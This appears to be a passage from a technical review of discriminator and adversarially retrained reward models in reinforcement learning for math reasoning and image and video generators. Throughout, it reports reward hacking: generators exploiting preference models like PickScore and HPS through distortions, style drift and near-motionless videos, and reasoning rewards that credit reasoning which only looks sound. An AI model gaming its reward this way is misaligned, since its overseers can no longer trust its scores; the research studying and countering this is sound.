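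The results still count against interpreting the bug-fixing experiment as evidence that a discriminator can't teach correctness. Damani and colleagues' discriminator was only as large as the policy, and it could rely on edit size. The answers in Bou and colleagues' tasks were short, so they offered few such clues. For the same reason, those tasks don't test VARL's main purpose, improving the style of correct answers.

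### Judging the reasoning step by step

A discriminator can also judge the reasoning that leads to an answer. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's mathematical reasoning into slices of about 320 tokens. A smaller model, the discriminator, marks each slice as sound or unsound. The reasoning model's reward is the proportion of sound slices, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

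The discriminator first learns from an OpenAI model's judgements of soundness. During joint training, it is rewarded for distinguishing reference reasoning from the policy's and for marking slices of reasoning as sound when the final answer is correct, so its labels reflect both source and correctness. The table shows each part's effect on scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

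| Reward for the policy | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Final answer only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Plus an ordinary model as a fixed critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Plus a fixed critic taught to judge slices | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Plus the same critic, trained to agree with final answers | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Plus the same critic, trained to recognise reference reasoning | 60.2 | 43.3 |
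| Plus the same critic, trained for both | 61.3 | 44.3 |

On the 2024 problems, about half of the 5-point gain over the final-answer reward came from teaching the critic to judge slices, and the rest came from training it alongside the policy. Each figure is an average over 30 runs, but one percentage point equals less than a third of a problem, so the ranking of the smaller changes is uncertain.

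Slice length mattered as much as any of these parts. Accuracy was 57.4% with slices of 160 tokens and 56.5% with slices of 1,120 tokens, about the same as without a discriminator. Liu and colleagues explain that short slices often contain no error, while very long ones nearly always contain at least one, so almost every slice gets the same label.

Because the two rewards are added, a wrong answer with every slice marked sound earns as much as a correct answer with no slices marked sound. This gives the model some credit for good reasoning that ends in a mistake, but it can also reward reasoning that only looks sound.

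*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a discriminator to distinguish the policy's current attempts from reference solutions, step by step. The references are mostly the policy's own solutions that reached the correct answer, and the method needs no outside reasoning. The policy then learns from a weighted combination of the discriminator's reward and the final-answer reward. The policy's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming rose from 48.9 to 57.5, though this gain includes the effect of both rewards.

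With this choice of reference data, if all the stored solutions come from the current policy, the density ratio of a partial solution is the chance of reaching the correct answer from that point, divided by the chance at the start. If the policy normally solves a problem 40% of the time, and a mistake lowers the chance to 10%, the step containing the mistake gets an ideal reward of log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39. The ideal discriminator gives the same information as the verifier for a finished solution, but for an unfinished one it can also show which steps made success more or less likely.

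## Can a discriminator correct a human preference model?

Image generators trained against a fixed preference model learn to make pictures that the model rates highly but people dislike. One remedy is to retrain the preference model during training, so that it learns to tell generated pictures from reference pictures. In the main experiment with this method, people preferred the quality of the resulting pictures in 70% of comparisons. But the retrained model partly measures resemblance to the reference pictures, and may penalise a picture for being better than the references.

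### How generators exploit a fixed preference model

PickScore and HPS, two widely used preference models for images, make many mistakes even on ordinary pictures. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that HPS predicted people's choices 73% of the time, while the best of the four models they tested was right 88% of the time. They also argue that training often pushes every picture towards the same target score, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Where a good picture can't reach the target, the generator can get closer only by exploiting the preference model's errors.

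Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a generator with a billion parameters, on four rewards:

- HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a fine-tuned language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

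HPS led to oversaturated colours and misplaced objects. Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes built around single objects, with lower aesthetic scores. All four rewards produced distorted pictures, with misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then tested the rewards on 202 pairs of pictures, with one distorted and one undistorted picture in each. HPS scored the undistorted picture higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143. Combining the two rewards made training steadier and the scores more balanced, but the sum didn't reliably penalise distortions because neither reward did.

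A reward aimed at the distortions worked better. The team used about 200 example pictures to refine the instructions for a general vision-language model, which then preferred the undistorted picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding this reward to HPS raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, though the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The generator had scored 0.36 for realism before HPS training, so HPS alone had improved realism on average despite the distortions.

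Other exploits appear only late in training. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, trained a generator on their own preference model and used PickScore as an independent check. Both scores rose at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell. By step 780 the generator was adding people to scenes that didn't call for them and drifting towards anime when the prompt didn't specify a realistic style. The team noticed that their preference model tended to give higher scores to pictures with people. Penalties for moving away from the starting model delayed the drift but didn't remove its cause.

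Preference models can also undervalue good pictures. *Position* (2025), a paper on aesthetic bias, reports that HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, scored deliberately unattractive professional photographs lower than clean generated pictures, even when the prompt asked for the unattractive style.

### How Adv-GRPO retrains the preference model

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, noticed that existing preference models gave many high-quality reference pictures low scores. Their method, Adv-GRPO, uses this as a warning sign. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), with reference pictures from a different generator, Qwen-Image, which made eight for each prompt. With PickScore as the reward, training works like this:

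1. SD3 makes 16 pictures for a prompt. PickScore scores them, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.
2. The program compares the average score of the generated pictures with that of the reference pictures.
3. If the generated pictures score higher, the program assumes that SD3 is exploiting PickScore. It retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network with the ordinary discriminator loss.
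4. SD3 continues training on the updated scores.

PickScore therefore starts as a preference model and becomes more of a discriminator with each run of step 3. The table gives the average score after training, apparently computed with the original PickScore.

| Training | PickScore |
|---|---|
| None (SD3) | 21.70 |
| Fixed PickScore | 22.82 |
| Fixed PickScore with a KL penalty | 21.84 |
| Retrained PickScore (Adv-GRPO) | 22.78 |

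The KL penalty gave up most of the gain in score, whereas retraining kept nearly all of it.

A second version of Adv-GRPO replaces the preference model with a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a frozen pretrained image network. The classifier learns to separate reference pictures from generated ones. It scores the whole picture and a random selection of patches, with 70% of the weight on the whole picture, and is updated ten times for every generator update.

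Mao and colleagues had 12 evaluators compare pictures from different models, using 100 prompts for each reward setting. The evaluators judged aesthetics, technical quality and match with the prompt separately.

| Adv-GRPO version | Compared with | Criterion | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | Fixed PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
| Retrained PickScore | SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
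| DINO classifier | SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO classifier | Fixed similarity to reference pictures | Quality | 66.3% |
| DINO classifier | Fixed similarity to reference pictures | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINO classifier | Fixed PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |

### What the human judgements show

PickScore clearly failed to measure something that mattered to the evaluators. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fixed-PickScore pictures' lead of 0.04 points implies that people would choose them about 51% of the time, yet the evaluators preferred the other pictures on quality in 70% of comparisons. The DINO version averaged only 21.90, which implies that it would lose to the fixed-PickScore version about 72% of the time, but it won 93.5% of the comparisons on quality. PickScore predicts overall choice, not quality alone, but that difference can hardly explain such a large reversal.

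Retraining only partly corrected PickScore. The retrained version beat SD3 on aesthetics but still had lower image quality than SD3, which had received no reward training. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of PickScore's bias remains.

Only Adv-GRPO used pictures from Qwen-Image, so its advantage over fixed PickScore could come from those pictures rather than from retraining the reward. The DINO version has a better control, a fixed reward for similarity to the reference pictures, measured in DINO's features. Adv-GRPO beat this control on quality and aesthetics, and won more than 70% of comparisons with supervised fine-tuning on both criteria. Access to reference pictures therefore doesn't explain the whole gain.

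The reference pictures came from Qwen-Image, so the discriminator's target was Qwen-Image's distribution, including its faults and tendencies. With anime or science-fiction pictures as references, the same procedure moved SD3 towards those styles. The evaluators' judgments therefore depend on the choice of reference pictures as well as the method.

The DINO classifier doesn't receive the prompt, but the generator still got better at following prompts. Its score on GenEval, which checks for requested objects, rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and its accuracy at rendering text rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Qwen-Image's pictures may contain clearer objects and more legible text, so learning to resemble them would improve both scores.

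Adv-GRPO's highest reported win rate over its fixed-reward counterpart, 85.3% for aesthetics, comes from a version trained to render text. That version's reward combined a text-reading program with a fixed measure of similarity to a reference picture. Because it had no trained discriminator, the result is not evidence for adversarial training, but it does show that reference pictures can counteract a narrow reward.

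The size of the human study is unclear. The main text reports 12,000 judgements, while the appendix describes three evaluators per question, or 300 judgements per 100 questions. With 100 questions, a 70% win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance whichever size is correct.

The appendix also reports that generated pictures outscored the reference pictures throughout training. If these scores come from the retrained model, PickScore never learned to rank the reference pictures higher, and step 3 would have kept running. The score would then be far from the density ratio that a perfect discriminator estimates, and PickScore's original preferences would still have strongly influenced it.

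### Is it the retraining that helps?

In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) test a discriminator that learns from reference pictures and then stays frozen, a comparison missing from Adv-GRPO's tests. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 13,000 pictures from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each prompt. The frozen reward model was in effect a discriminator that stopped learning, because it had learned from pairs of a Gemini picture and a FLUX picture. The table gives scores on UniGen-Bench, which tests prompt following, and on HPSv3.

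| Training | Steps | UniGen-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.8 | 8.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 58.2 | 9.28 |
| Frozen reward model | 50 | 59.8 | 10.18 |
| Frozen reward model | 400 | 58.0 | 8.90 |
| Retrained discriminator | 400 | 62.2 | 10.82 |
| Retrained discriminator | 800 | 63.4 | 11.17 |
| Online DPO | 400 | 62.8 | 10.73 |

The frozen model helped for 50 steps, but by step 400 most of the gain in HPSv3 had disappeared. With the retrained discriminator, both scores were still rising at step 800. All these scores are automatic, and HPSv3 has the biases described above, but the two measures agree.

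Online DPO (direct preference optimisation) did about as well without a discriminator. It repeatedly pairs a Gemini picture with a new one from FLUX, always treats the Gemini picture as better, and trains FLUX on that preference. Ma and colleagues object that this penalises FLUX even when its picture is good, whereas a discriminator can give a good picture a high score. The table doesn't show this advantage at 400 steps. A second version of their method, which uses the discriminator's score as a reward instead of following its gradient, reached 64.8 on UniGen-Bench at 400 steps but collapsed in longer training.

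Retraining a preference model doesn't always stop a generator from exploiting it. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, trained a video generator, Wan2.1, against a preference model that works on compressed video. In one run with the preference model frozen, the score it gave the videos rose from 0.64 to 0.74 in 1,000 steps, while the share of videos with clear motion fell from 68% to 28%. When they kept retraining the preference model, that share first rose to 84–90%, depending on the learning rate, and then fell to 17–19%. The nearly motionless videos scored well on tests of frame-to-frame consistency.

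Su and colleagues trace this collapse to the target score. Their preference model could barely separate real videos from generated ones and gave both about 0.55, but the generator was trained towards a score of 0.9. When they set the target to the score of a real video for the same prompt, 69% of videos still had clear motion after 100 steps, compared with 57% under the old target. This fits Ba and colleagues' argument that using a single target for every prompt encourages exploitation.

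### AdvDMD and its controls

*AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminator's score as a reward while distilling slow image generators into fast ones. It builds on DMD2, an earlier distillation method that trains a discriminator and sends its gradient to the generator. AdvDMD also uses the discriminator's score as a GRPO reward, scores each partly denoised picture separately, and keeps training the discriminator throughout. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DPG-Bench, which tests how well pictures follow detailed prompts.

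| Version | Sampling steps | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 84.55 |
| DMD2 | 4 | 82.38 |
| AdvDMD, discriminator reward only | 4 | 84.06 |
| AdvDMD with HPS and CLIPScore added | 4 | 84.65 |

The discriminator reward recovered most of what DMD2 had lost, but the fast model matched the original only when training also used two fixed rewards, HPS and CLIPScore (which measures how well a picture matches its prompt). On GenEval, adding the fixed rewards made almost no difference (0.706 and 0.707).

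Wang and colleagues also trained four-step generators on HPS or PickScore alone, and the pictures were blurred and oddly coloured. Training on HPS raised the HPS score from 0.282 to 0.324 but lowered a separate quality score from 4.14 to 3.91. These generators were trained without distillation, though, and the starting scores come from the original model running 40 steps, so some of the blur may come from using so few steps. A fairer control would keep the distillation and replace only the discriminator's reward with a fixed one. The study also did not test a frozen discriminator or include human evaluation, so it shows that a discriminator's score can be a useful reward, but not that retraining the discriminator prevented exploitation.

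### Can the retrained model reward something better than its references?

Suppose 10% of the reference pictures are excellent and the rest are good, while the generator's pictures are half excellent and half good. A correct preference model scores the excellent pictures higher. A perfect discriminator gives excellent pictures a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and good ones 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Training the generator against this discriminator would make excellent pictures rarer in its output.

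Adv-GRPO's rule for retraining has the same weakness. Generated pictures can outscore reference pictures because the generator has found an exploit or because they are better, and the rule treats both cases as exploitation. The harm may be small if the reference pictures come from a much stronger generator. Retraining only two layers probably preserves some of PickScore's original ranking, but Mao and colleagues did not measure how well the retrained model predicted human choices.

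Su and colleagues tried to preserve the ranking. They argue that a model trained only to separate real videos from generated ones learns "realness" and not quality, so they added real videos of poor quality to the training data. With s for the raw score, the preference model's loss is

−log σ(s(good real) − s(generated)) − 0.5 log σ(s(good real) − s(poor real))

The second term requires good real videos to score higher than poor ones, which scoring realism alone can't achieve. It still provides a signal when generated videos become indistinguishable from real ones. This is a sensible way to keep information about quality, but the reported comparisons change the generator's objective rather than this term, so the term's own effect is unknown.

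The method also doesn't reward the generator for surpassing the reference videos. The generator's reward term has no effect once its video scores as high as the matching real one, which happened in 44% of generator steps. In some respects, the quality of the generator's videos fell towards that of the references. The imaging quality of motionless videos dropped from 70.4 to 66.2, which the team links to the low resolution of the training videos. The preference model isn't solely responsible for this shift, because two other terms in the loss also pull the generator towards the real videos.

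The overall benefit is uncertain too. The paper's main table gives an average of 84.05 on six quality measures, up from 81.38 for the original model. But the appendix's two runs with the full method average only 81.0 and 81.4.

AdvDMD doesn't show a generator surpassing its references either. Its fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored slightly higher than the original model, but it learned from the Adv-GRPO pictures, which Qwen-Image had made. Qwen-Image scores 88.32 on DPG-Bench, well above the fast model's 84.65. A direct test would start with a generator whose pictures people already prefer to the references in some respect, train it against the discriminator, and ask people whether they still prefer its pictures in that respect.

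### Correcting a preference model with explicit checks

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, corrected a preference model without reference pictures. They trained the model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures from two unnamed models. More votes helped, but even this model was a poor reward by itself. When they used it alone to train FLUX.2-dev, the scores it gave kept rising, while the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. At its best, the trained FLUX.2-dev won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original, according to an AI judge.

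Adding a checklist of what the prompt asked for raised the win rate to 58.9%. A second checklist penalised unrequested additions, but only for prompts that called for strict adherence, raising it to 64.2%. The team then examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits: garbled text and a drift towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style. They trained another version in which a picture with either fault lost any positive preference reward. This version won 63.5% of comparisons, so it was no better overall, but it failed on different prompts. Averaging the parameters of the two versions raised the win rate to 66.0%.

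Cancelling the reward worked much better than giving the generator a bonus for avoiding the faults. The bonus gave a win rate of only 52.6%. Ban and colleagues explain that a bonus for passing a check gives the generator another score to exploit.

People also preferred the final model in blind comparisons on Arena, where it scored 1,202 to the original's 1,133. That gap corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The preference model had learned from votes on the same site, so this test somewhat favours it.

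The study doesn't include a discriminator, so it can't show which correction works better. Explicit checks catch only the faults someone thought to look for, but they work without a better set of pictures for the model to imitate. The same approach, without the checks for exploits, also improved Ideogram-4, which was already the highest-rated open model on Arena. Training Ideogram-4 against a discriminator would have required reference pictures from a closed model or from human photographers and artists.
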